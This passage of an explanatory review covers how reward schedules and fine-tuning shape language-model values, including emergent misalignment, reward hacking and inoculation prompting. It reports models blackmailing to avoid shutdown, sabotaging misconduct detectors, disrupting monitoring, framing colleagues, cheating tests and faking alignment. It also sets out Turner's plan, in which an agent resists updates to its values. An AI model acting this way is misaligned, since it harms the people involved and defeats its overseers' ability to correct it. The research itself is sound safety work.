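To test whether the trained values held up under pressure, Jagadeesh and colleagues first used prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, such as a medical adviser who gives misleading and overconfident advice. With this prompt, the comparison model's average score over five evaluations of health and mental health fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of nearly two thirds. The trait-trained model's score fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, a loss of roughly a quarter.

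A prompt that asked for harmful answers on mental health gave a similar result, lowering the comparison model's score by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by 0.032. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model still responded to prompts. All five evaluations concerned health, which was one of the training domains, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would be as resistant to a prompt telling it to cheat at programming.

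Harmful training is a more severe test because it changes the model's weights. The researchers fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers and measured how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | Fall in the model without reinforcement learning | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
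| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice. In the trait-trained model, the damage spread much less to other kinds of conduct.

The left-hand column comes from a model that had not yet gone through any reinforcement learning, and the test doesn't include the comparison model with standard training. The protection could therefore come from the rewards for good traits or from a long course of reinforcement learning of any kind, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. The evidence on this point, which matters most for final values, is encouraging but lacks the control that makes the other results convincing.

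Persistence is also a drawback if the developers have chosen the model's character badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that methods for entrenching a good character might entrench a bad one too.

### What good scores reveal about motive

A model that cares about telling the truth would do well on these benchmarks, but so would a reward-seeking model that has learned that graders like honest answers and suspects that a grader is reading. The OpenAI team partly addressed this with 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations (calculated from the overall average). The model may behave better when it recognises a test, or ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement.

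The model from the run with only health conversations had the same training data as the comparison model for 95% of the computing, so the two learned nearly the same things about what coding graders accept. A reward-seeker that had learned separately what each kind of grader rewards would have had no new reason to cheat less at programming, but one with a single, general idea of what graders reward might have. The result therefore counts against some forms of reward-seeking but not others, although the researchers did not test this inference from the design.

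Developers also can't settle the matter by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers could run a more direct test with the invented documents that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. The documents would teach a trait-trained model that its grader rewards finishing the task by any means, and researchers would then check whether the model still keeps its promises.

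### The open replication

OpenAI did not release its training environments. In December 2026 Samyani and Jozdien built their own version and published the code, data and trained models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps with GRPO, adjusting a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 51,200 answers.

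This small run reproduced the main results. The model showed the rewarded traits in domains left out of training, did better on alignment benchmarks and was better at resisting prompts to play harmful characters. The effect evidently does not depend on OpenAI's private data or on a very large training run.

Two newer models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Inkling 2 Small, gained much less from the same recipe. Nemotron, introduced in August, has 30 billion parameters (Briski, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard*, 2026), and Inkling has 594 billion (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Size alone probably doesn't explain the smaller gains, because Nemotron isn't much bigger than GPT-OSS-20B.

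Samyani and Jozdien suggest two explanations, weak training data and less room for improvement. Both are plausible because GRPO learns only from differences between answers. As models improve, they will more often give 16 equally good answers to a prompt, or answers whose scores differ only because of noise in the grading, unless the conversations also become harder. Models should still have something left to learn, because although OpenAI's scores for the traits rose from o3 through GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, corrigibility and openness about the model's own thinking remained comparatively weak.

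The replication therefore confirms that chosen rewards can broadly change a model's conduct, but also shows that designers can't yet expect a reward schedule that worked on one model to have similar results on another.

### Teaching with examples and documents

Anthropic pursued the same goal mainly by training models on text, with a smaller role for reward. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known failure in which earlier models from several developers took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Some older Claude models used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

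Training on cases like the test, in which the AI faces a temptation and behaves well, improved the test score but not the results of Anthropic's separate, broader audits of conduct. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on artificial temptations, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. These models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

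Kutasov and colleagues then tried "difficult advice" examples, in which an AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The AI has nothing to gain and no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Training on three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The advice conversations reduced misconduct on the test to nearly zero, and the model also did better on the separate audits.

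In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to predict text, as in pretraining. The text consisted of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, and stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of it resembled the blackmail test, but the rate of misconduct on that test fell from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. They had two other reasons to expect the documents to help: a detailed picture of Claude's character might let later training on a few of its features bring out the rest, and stories of good AIs might improve the model's general idea of how an AI behaves. The second reason resembles the result in *Alignment Pretraining*, where documents about well-behaved AI also reduced misconduct.

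The coin game also suggests a simpler explanation for why training on cases like the test failed. Throughout such training, "do not harm people" and "behave well when a story offers a chance to blackmail someone" lead to the same answers, and the second rule is narrower and may be easier to learn. A model trained as an adviser can't rely on the narrower rule, because the usual signs of the test are missing, so it has to learn something about the dilemma itself. This explanation fits the results, but Kutasov and colleagues' experiments don't establish that it is right.

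To test whether these lessons last, researchers used reinforcement learning in environments aimed at harmlessness to further train copies of a small Claude model that had learned from different sets of text. The copies that began with better conduct kept their lead throughout training on the dilemmas, adherence to the constitution and the broader audit. This is consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that supervised fine-tuning accounts for many of Gemini's traits. The test was less demanding than OpenAI's, because rewards for harmlessness don't conflict with the aims of a model that already tries to avoid harm.

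Examples and documents can also help a model learn more from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, also from May 2026, Anthropic reports that alignment training generalises better if the model first learns the document describing its intended conduct.

### Where alignment training falls short

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, the same company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, gave a less hopeful assessment. Lindsey wrote for the team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In the same update, Lindsey mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

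New tests also keep revealing failures. After the progress on blackmail, researchers at Anthropic searched a wide range of simulated workplaces and found models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels that monitoring systems rely on. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases don't indicate how often a typical model behaves this way. But the cases do show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still commit serious misconduct elsewhere.

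None of this contradicts OpenAI's results, which are mostly averages. A nine-point gain can be broad and still leave many failures. The model trained on health conversations nearly tripled its score for avoiding reward hacking in impossible coding tasks, but only to 0.40 out of 1. Lindsey's "often" also allows for exceptions, and the advice data and the health conversations may be among them. A designer needs a way to predict which training will generalise.

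### What the successful training had in common

One possible explanation is that the situations were difficult. OpenAI's conversations and Anthropic's dilemmas both put good aims in conflict, so a fixed habit such as refusing or adding a warning would often have given a poor answer. As in the mazes and the coin game, situations where a simple substitute fails leave fewer alternatives to the intended goal for the model to learn. Neither team tested this by comparing hard conversations with easy ones, so it remains an inference.

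Variety probably matters too, but the health experiment showed that one domain, rather than twelve, was enough to improve conduct in others. The variety that matters may be in the traits and in the conflicts between them. Researchers could test this with the replication's open code by keeping the number of conversations fixed and varying how many traits and kinds of conflict they cover.

Anthropic's experiments, in which the model read or imitated explanations of why an action was right, are good evidence that stating reasons helps. Stated reasons can't be essential, though, because OpenAI's model improved through rewards. Its developers had written their reasons into the marking criteria, which the training turned into a score. A pretrained model may be able to infer the reasons if enough different scores point to the same ones. If so, the same rewards would teach much less to a model that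 had never read about honesty or medical care. The maze agents, which started from random weights, would then be a poor guide to what rewards can do in a language model.

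## How the same reward can teach different lessons

When OpenAI rewarded a model for careful answers about health, the model also cheated less at programming. Bad behavior can also spread from one task to others, and how far it spreads depends on how the model interprets its own actions. Researchers have trained models on the same actions and produced very different behavior on other tasks by changing only a sentence or two in the instructions.

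### Insecure code and its stated purpose

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Every answer had a security flaw, but nothing in the examples pointed this out, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The team published the experiment in *Nature* in January 2026. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this pattern emergent misalignment.

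The rate varies widely with the questions and the model. It was 5.9% on a larger set of questions, as Quanta Magazine reports, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave such answers only when the researchers asked it for code. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), Carlos Carrasco-Farré notes that some newer models reached about 50%.

These models learned by imitation, without any reward, so the experiment is evidence about how models generalise from what they learn to write, and only indirectly about reward schedules.

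In one control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The researchers suggested that the request made it unnecessary to assume bad intentions behind the code. Someone who puts flaws in a stranger's program is malicious or careless, while someone who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful. If training draws out one of many characters a model can play, as the persona account proposes, the two sets of examples point to different characters even though the code is the same.

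### From cheating on tests to sabotage

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of the same effect in reinforcement learning. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), Anthropic taught a pretrained model several ways to make a faulty program appear to pass its tests, through the prompt in some versions and through further training on invented documents in others. The model then practised on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where these tricks earned full reward.

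The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct. Training had not rewarded any of these other behaviors.

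MacDiarmid and colleagues measured the wider misconduct with six tests, including Betley and colleagues' questions, further questions about the model's goals and alignment, and situations where the model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

Anthropic then trained the model with rewards based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misconduct disappeared from the chat-like tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that up to 70% of the earlier misconduct remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. A designer who tested the model only in chats would have concluded that the later rewards had fixed it.

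### Replications with open models

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the study with open models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. When the prompt described the tricks, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings, even though the prompt told them not to. When the models knew the tricks only from invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

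The wider misconduct was much less consistent. The table shows results for the Olmo models that learned from documents, with two runs for each size that differed only in random seed.

| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Misaligned answers about alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
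| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

Overall misconduct was clearly higher in the 32B model than in a comparison model given the same training with the tricks disabled. The evidence was weaker for the 7B model because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. In two of the four models, reading the documents alone raised misconduct before they received any rewards. Anthropic had not found this effect.

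Golechha and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weaker effect. Their tasks allowed only three tricks, which a model could memorise without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. Open models may also have a weaker association between cheating on tests and being a bad character, or a weaker sense of being a particular character. In either of these last two cases, rewarding cheating would change a model's values less because the model would link its cheating less strongly to its own character.

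A second replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), found a clearer effect, using a simple, openly published training environment and four or five separate runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other ways, and removing the opportunities to cheat reduced this broader misalignment.

### Giving permission

It is hard to find and close every loophole in a large set of training tasks, so Anthropic tried changing the instructions instead, a method called inoculation prompting. During training, developers tell the model in the prompt that the exploit is acceptable, or even ask for it. They leave this instruction out after training.

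Cheating still earned the same rewards, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, according to Dubiński and colleagues' account of the study. The Decoder reports that prompts strictly warning against cheating led to much more misconduct than prompts encouraging it, and that Anthropic now uses permission to cheat as a backstop when it trains Claude. When a model cheats despite a warning, it is practising disobedience, but with permission it is doing roughly what the prompt says.

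The open replications disagree about how well this works. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six different instructions, and on two of their tests the models that misbehaved most had permission to cheat. This could easily be chance, because they ran each instruction only once and results varied widely between seeds elsewhere in the study. *Shallow Beliefs*, which had more runs, confirmed that permission reduces misconduct, both when the model learned the tricks from its prompt and when it learned them from documents.

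Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in supervised fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on solutions that all cheated by fitting the one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model gave more correct solutions and cheated less than before training. It had apparently learned to write code and follow instructions, and to associate cheating with being asked to cheat.

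Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but often still used capitals. They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples. This almost eliminated the emergent misalignment, so the model mostly did not learn the malice that the prompt described, but it still wrote insecure code without the instruction.

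### Why permission might work

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising. If the prompt already makes an answer in Spanish likely, training has little to correct, so it does little to change the model's general behavior.

The coin example can be adapted to show this. Suppose a model shows an unwanted trait with probability

$$P = \sigma(g + i\,x),$$

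where $g$ is its general tendency, $i$ is the effect of an added instruction, and $x$ is 1 when the instruction is present and 0 when it isn't. At first the model shows the trait 1% of the time without the instruction, which makes $g$ about −4.6. Training then pushes the trait up until it appears 99% of the time, which requires a sum of about 4.6. Since the instruction is present throughout, $g$ and $i$ rise by equal amounts, like the two weights in the coin example.

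If an instruction makes the trait appear half the time before any training, the sum starts at 0. Training then only has to add 4.6, and half of that goes to $g$. As a result, $g$ ends at −2.3, and the model shows the trait 9% of the time once the instruction is removed. The table gives the results for other instructions.

| Instruction during training | Trait with the instruction, before training | Trait without the instruction, after training |
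|---|---|---|
| Forbids the trait | 0.1% | 76% |
| Has no bearing on it | 1% | 50% |
| Allows it | 50% | 9% |
| Strongly asks for it | 90% | 3% |

The order matches the experiments. In Anthropic's study, warnings did worse than permission, and Wichers and colleagues found that prompts worked better the more strongly they brought out the unwanted behaviour before training. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of their five cases. In the fifth, no prompt brought out the behaviour beforehand, so they couldn't choose between prompts this way. The percentages don't apply to real models, which won't give one added sentence as much weight as all their other habits.

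Tan and colleagues tested the idea by creating an association from scratch. They first trained a model to answer in capitals under one name and in Spanish under another. Prompts that relied on this association worked as inoculations only after this training. Their wording was the same before and after, so their effect came from the association the model had learned.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues explain their own result slightly differently. On this account, the model learned in pretraining that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, and permission to cheat interrupts that association. This explains more directly why the model can keep cheating while its other conduct improves. The two accounts are compatible if unauthorised cheating is surprising because of the kind of character it implies.

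Changing a model's beliefs about cheating may do less to prevent misalignment than changing its instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to replace the inoculation prompt with training on invented documents. The model's behaviour suggested that it had absorbed the intended belief, but learning to cheat still made it more misaligned. A belief may change what the model learns from cheating only if the model draws on that belief while it cheats, and it is more likely to draw on an instruction in the prompt.

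The method is also sensitive to wording. In one of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on examples of agreeing with users who were always right became too ready to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### What permission leaves behind

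In the example with two weights, the trained model still shows the trait 99% of the time when the instruction is present, because $i$ has grown along with $g$. A prompt that resembles the instruction could also bring out the trait. If the model responds to such a prompt half as strongly, so that $x$ is 0.5, the trait appears 9% of the time before training and 76% afterwards.

Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of hidden misconduct in real models. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with Tan and colleagues' instruction about malice, then asked it Betley and colleagues' questions under various other instructions. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led it to give misaligned answers, but did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

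In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them without inoculation called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as those examples. When the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was included in training but not in the test, the model almost never did this in nine of ten runs. Adding the instruction to the test raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. The results varied greatly between seeds, and after training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer instructions brought the persona back.

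The opposite instruction probably works because the model responds to what a prompt resembles as well as to its instructions. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the network's internal activity under different prompts. Prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity in activity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in text alone. Developers who know the inoculation prompt could use such a measure to search for dangerous prompts.

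Other remedies leave similar traces of misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then tested them with and without an instruction to format replies as code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the instruction, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with it. The insecure code examples with a legitimate purpose had seemed harmless in the original experiment, but after training on them, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar explanation about teaching. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

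Later training worked better. A GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conduct gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the formatting instruction. That was still about ten times its rate without the instruction.

All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and most used examples that other models had written. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned in writing before it answered. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences separately:

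| Change to the training data | Model | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt: before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers instead of another model's | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Written reasoning added to another model's answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 3.1% |

When trained on its own answers, GPT-4.1 also stopped reacting to prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt, but Qwen3-32B didn't benefit in the same way. Some of the improvement from reasoning seems to come from the format, since deleting the reasoning but keeping the markers around it still lowered DeepSeek's rate to 6.3%. Permission may therefore be safer in reinforcement learning than these experiments suggest, though nobody has searched as thoroughly for triggers in a model trained with reinforcement learning.

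Designers may find it hard to know which instructions to test. A model can pass Betley and colleagues' questions, or any other fixed set, and still behave badly under an instruction nobody thought to include.

### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

If instructions can stop a model from learning bad values when it is rewarded for cheating, they might also make it learn to cheat when it is rewarded for honest work. Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), after Alex Turner suggested that a model might learn the wrong thing even if its answers were judged perfectly.

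Azarbal and Gillioz used programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by treating that case specially. They encouraged GPT-4o-mini in a system prompt to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They generated ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the remaining data by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the system prompt.

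In one experiment, researchers trained a model on honest answers that had been generated with a prompt encouraging cheating. When they removed the prompt for training, the model afterwards cheated more on new problems of the same kind. When they left the prompt in, it cheated less. The answers were honest in both cases, so the difference came from whether the prompt was present during training.

This is the reverse of inoculation. The encouraging prompt led the model to write about passing the tests in its reasoning, even when it then solved the problem properly. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. With the prompt removed, nothing in the request explained this focus on the tests, so the model learned to focus on them without being prompted.

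GPT-4o-mini's answers may instead have carried a hidden statistical trace that affects only the same model. To check, Azarbal and Gillioz trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But in every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it, so a trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-4.1 models may have cheated less because they were already inclined to think about cheating and mainly learned from the examples to decide against it.

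Turner saw the result as support for the view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Training had favoured honest answers, but also thinking about dishonest ones. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, but its method was similar. If a model writes answers and then trains on those that pass a filter, under the same prompt, the average update is the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing, 0 for failing and no baseline. The experiment differed from ordinary reinforcement learning because it changed the prompt between writing the answers and training on them.

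One commenter on the post distinguished the claim that training makes a written line of reasoning more common from the claim that it strengthens whatever internal computation produced the answer. The experiment supports the first claim, but the second doesn't follow, because an update changes the weights in whatever way most easily makes the same words more likely, and this may not be how the model originally produced them. Several people suggested training on the answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. If cheating still rose, the written reasoning could not be the main cause.

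The model learned to make remarks about the tests even though they did not help make these answers correct, much as an agent learns the detours it took in a successful episode. Others questioned how new this lesson was, since researchers had long worried about agents that earn high reward for the wrong reasons, but in most of those cases the wrong reason helps the agent earn its reward.

Azarbal and Gillioz think this process is almost certainly not why today's leading models cheat. They are concerned about any training that leads models to think more about cheating for other reasons, because better detection of cheating wouldn't stop that habit from spreading. Developers can also use the effect deliberately. Dubiński and colleagues describe later work by Azarbal and others in which a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misconduct and is then trained on those answers under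 a prompt that permits it. This teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to.

### Shortcuts that outlast their rewards

Prompts affect what a model learns from a loophole, but the loophole has its own lasting effects. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, studied these effects in four small training environments, each with a flaw the model wasn't told about. In one, the model could earn more reward by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. In the other three, it could exploit a crude measure of quality, change its own recorded score, or overstate how sure it was of its answers.

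The models often found these shortcuts. Their performance on the intended task sometimes stayed the same or improved, and in those cases a developer watching only that performance would not have noticed them. The shortcuts carried over to some other tasks in limited ways, which is closer to the uneven results of Golechha and colleagues than to the broad misconduct in Anthropic's study.

Shortcuts also spread between models. When a capable model that had learned a shortcut wrote training examples, other models learned the shortcut by imitating those examples, without receiving the flawed reward themselves.

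In several cases, a shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than from one that had learned it by imitation. Later training never penalised the maze agents' old goals, but these shortcuts sometimes survived training meant to remove them. Correcting a faulty reward may therefore not undo what a model has already learned from it.

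## Designing a schedule in advance, and the reasons it may fail

Because later training may fail to remove what earlier rewards taught, a designer would ideally plan the whole schedule before training begins. In 2022 Alex Turner wrote the most detailed plan of this kind, for an AI that would want to make diamonds. Nobody has carried it out. The plan relies on shard theory's account of how people form values, and critics have attacked both.

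### Values built by reward

Daniel Filan, introducing Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), said that shard theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, gives the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue. The sugar activates an innate reward circuit. This circuit can't recognise a lollipop, so it strengthens whatever brain activity is new, perhaps everything that began in the past 30 seconds. Accidental activity, like a random kick, won't come before many other rewards, but a tendency to reach for bright red discs leads to more lollipops, so it keeps growing. If crying brings a lollipop within reach, crying is strengthened too. Over the years, simple reactions like these combine into large, flexible shards.

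The brain also forms concepts by learning to predict what it will see and hear. According to the theory, most shards come to concern these concepts rather than the reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile triggering the reward. As in Turner's pizza example, the reward reinforces the thoughts that led to it, and the person ends up valuing the friendship.

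Pope and Turner argue that an AI designer may not need a reward that defines the goal perfectly. People are the only general intelligences known to develop human values, and they develop them from reward circuits too crude to recognise friendship or honesty. Udell adds that even partial success would be valuable. If human values made up only a few of a powerful AI's shards, the AI might still secure some of what people care about when it weighed its values against each other.

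One commenter objected that people learn to cooperate because others of similar ability reward and punish them, and that a much more powerful AI wouldn't be in that position. The shard theorists replied that reward in the brain is what changes a person, and that developers control an AI's rewards far more completely than any society controls a person's. This addresses the imbalance of power during training, but the commenter also worried that an AI that deceives the people judging it gets rewarded for the deception, and that more capable AIs will find deception easier.

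### The heritability objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that the theory treats the newborn mind as too much of a blank slate. Miller's evidence was heritability, which is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes:

$$H^2 = \frac{\text{variance due to genes}}{\text{total variance}}.$$

A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, found an average heritability of 0.49. Political values have a heritability of about 0.4, and moral and religious values are also heritable. Miller also pointed out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. Heritability should fall with age if genes set up a few reward circuits before birth and experience shaped everything else.

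Pope replied that genes can affect values by affecting the reward circuits, which differ between people and keep acting throughout life. An artificial agent shows the same trend, since it starts out acting at random and its behaviour depends more on its reward function as training goes on. Pope had roughly guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a given trait, including values. Shard theorists think genes can't easily attach a fear directly to the concept of death, because that concept won't form in a predictable place in the brain. Miller thought this argument would also imply that genes can't easily build spines and eyes, which they do without having to locate anything in a finished body.

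The heritability figures can't show how genes influence values. If a gene makes sweetness more rewarding, its carriers will tend to like juice more, and twin studies will find that a taste for juice is heritable even though every child had to learn it. But Miller's objection still weakens the lesson for AI. Turner accepted that if most of the brain's circuits were not learned from scratch, the theory's account of how rewards build values would deserve less weight. And if evolution adjusted human reward circuits over millions of years, human kindness is evidence that a suitable reward system exists, but not that designers will find one easily.

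### A plan for an agent that wants diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) chose making diamonds as the AI's goal because it avoids the question of what future people want. The plan counts as a success if the AI makes a great many diamonds, even if it kills everyone, as it does in Turner's story. The AI may also have other goals. Turner thinks an agent devoted to a single quantity would be extremely hard to create. He regards the plan as a template with many invented details.

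Training begins without rewards. A large network learns to predict text, images and other data that mention or show diamonds more often than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. These stages are meant to give the network a concept of a diamond that its first reward can strengthen.

The designers then train the agent with a policy gradient, rewarding it for approaching diamonds. To stop it from learning a simpler goal, they replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the agent for approaching them.

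| What the agent sees | Reward for approaching it | Simpler goal that this makes costly |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond | Positive | |
| A sapphire | Negative | Go to gems |
| A white, shiny object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Go to shiny things |
| A small object that isn't a diamond | Negative | Go to small things |
| Five chairs | Negative | Go to objects |

Designing a schedule in advance applies the remedy from the coin game before anything has gone wrong. Turner suggests examining which features of the network a diamond activates, and choosing scenes until only the diamond feature separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. The designers could also put the word "diamond" under each diamond to activate the concept more strongly. Occasional mistakes in the rewards would weaken the goal a little but not ruin it.

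The timing matters as much as the choice of scenes. At this stage, the agent doesn't know that it is being trained and can't plan over many steps, so it can't behave well just to protect some other goal. The updates therefore act on its real tendencies.

Next, the designers offer a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They reward the agent for taking the gamble, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalise it for taking the certain option. The agent should come to prefer more diamonds to fewer, although Turner notes that it may also come to care somewhat more about reward. If the gamble were always worth more, the agent could equally well learn to like gambling, so the designers would also need to include choices in which the certain option is worth more.

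The tasks then become harder. At first the agent only has to walk to a diamond, and later it has to win at chess or find its way through real mazes. Each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Turner expects the diamond goal to strengthen the most because diamonds are present every time, whereas a skill such as solving mazes helps in only some tasks. The goal should also help preserve the concept behind it. Once the agent earns its rewards by looking for diamonds, the blocking that Brown and Young saw in their mazes should keep an odder concept that fits those rewards equally well from gaining much strength.

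Turner expects the agent to have only a weak desire for reward itself, because it forms its diamond goal before it understands its training, though pretraining could change that order. Turner also expects the agent to develop goals such as winning games and pleasing people, and a stronger desire for power, because power helps with many tasks.

### How the agent is meant to keep its goal

As the agent gets better at predicting the world, it also has to predict its own behaviour. Turner compares this to a person who wants pretzels only when some are nearby. Unless they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they would walk past a bag of pretzels. The agent eventually learns how rewards change its values, and from then on it has a reason to control those changes.

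Let $v$ be the agent's present values and $v'$ the values it would have after some update. Write $F(v)$ and $F(v')$ for the futures it expects in each case, and $U_v$ for how good a future is by its present values. The agent will want to prevent the update if

$$U_v\big(F(v)\big) > U_v\big(F(v')\big).$$

An agent that wants diamonds expects to make fewer of them if it stops wanting them, so it resists the change. In Turner's story, the agent first tests updates on isolated copies of itself. It also sets up alarms that restore an earlier checkpoint if its values drift, and can cancel a bad update by briefly setting the learning rate to zero. Turner thinks keeping its values stable would be easier for the agent than aligning AI is for people, because the agent can read its own weights and its successors are modified versions of itself.

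Finally, the agent settles conflicts between its own values. Suppose it passes up a brief chance to obtain 100 distant diamonds because it likes looking at the ones nearby. Collecting the distant diamonds first and looking at the nearby ones later would have served both desires better. Turner expects the agent to notice such losses and combine its shards into one consistent set of values, in which diamonds have a large share.

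Turner lists several open questions, including whether shard theory applies to AI at all and how to ensure that the agent forms both the concept of a diamond and a desire for diamonds. Another is what happens when the agent's picture of itself changes. For example, an agent that believes it is a robot may value being near diamonds, then discover that it is a program spread across many servers. It is unclear what "near" would then mean to it.

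A commenter pointed out that the plan relies repeatedly on path dependence, since each stage has to build on the goal from the stage before. Each weight moves less in a larger network, so a very large network might strengthen every goal that fits the rewards instead of developing the one it learned first. The commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore path dependence. Harwani and Zheng's experiments on larger networks fit both points.

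### Soares's objections

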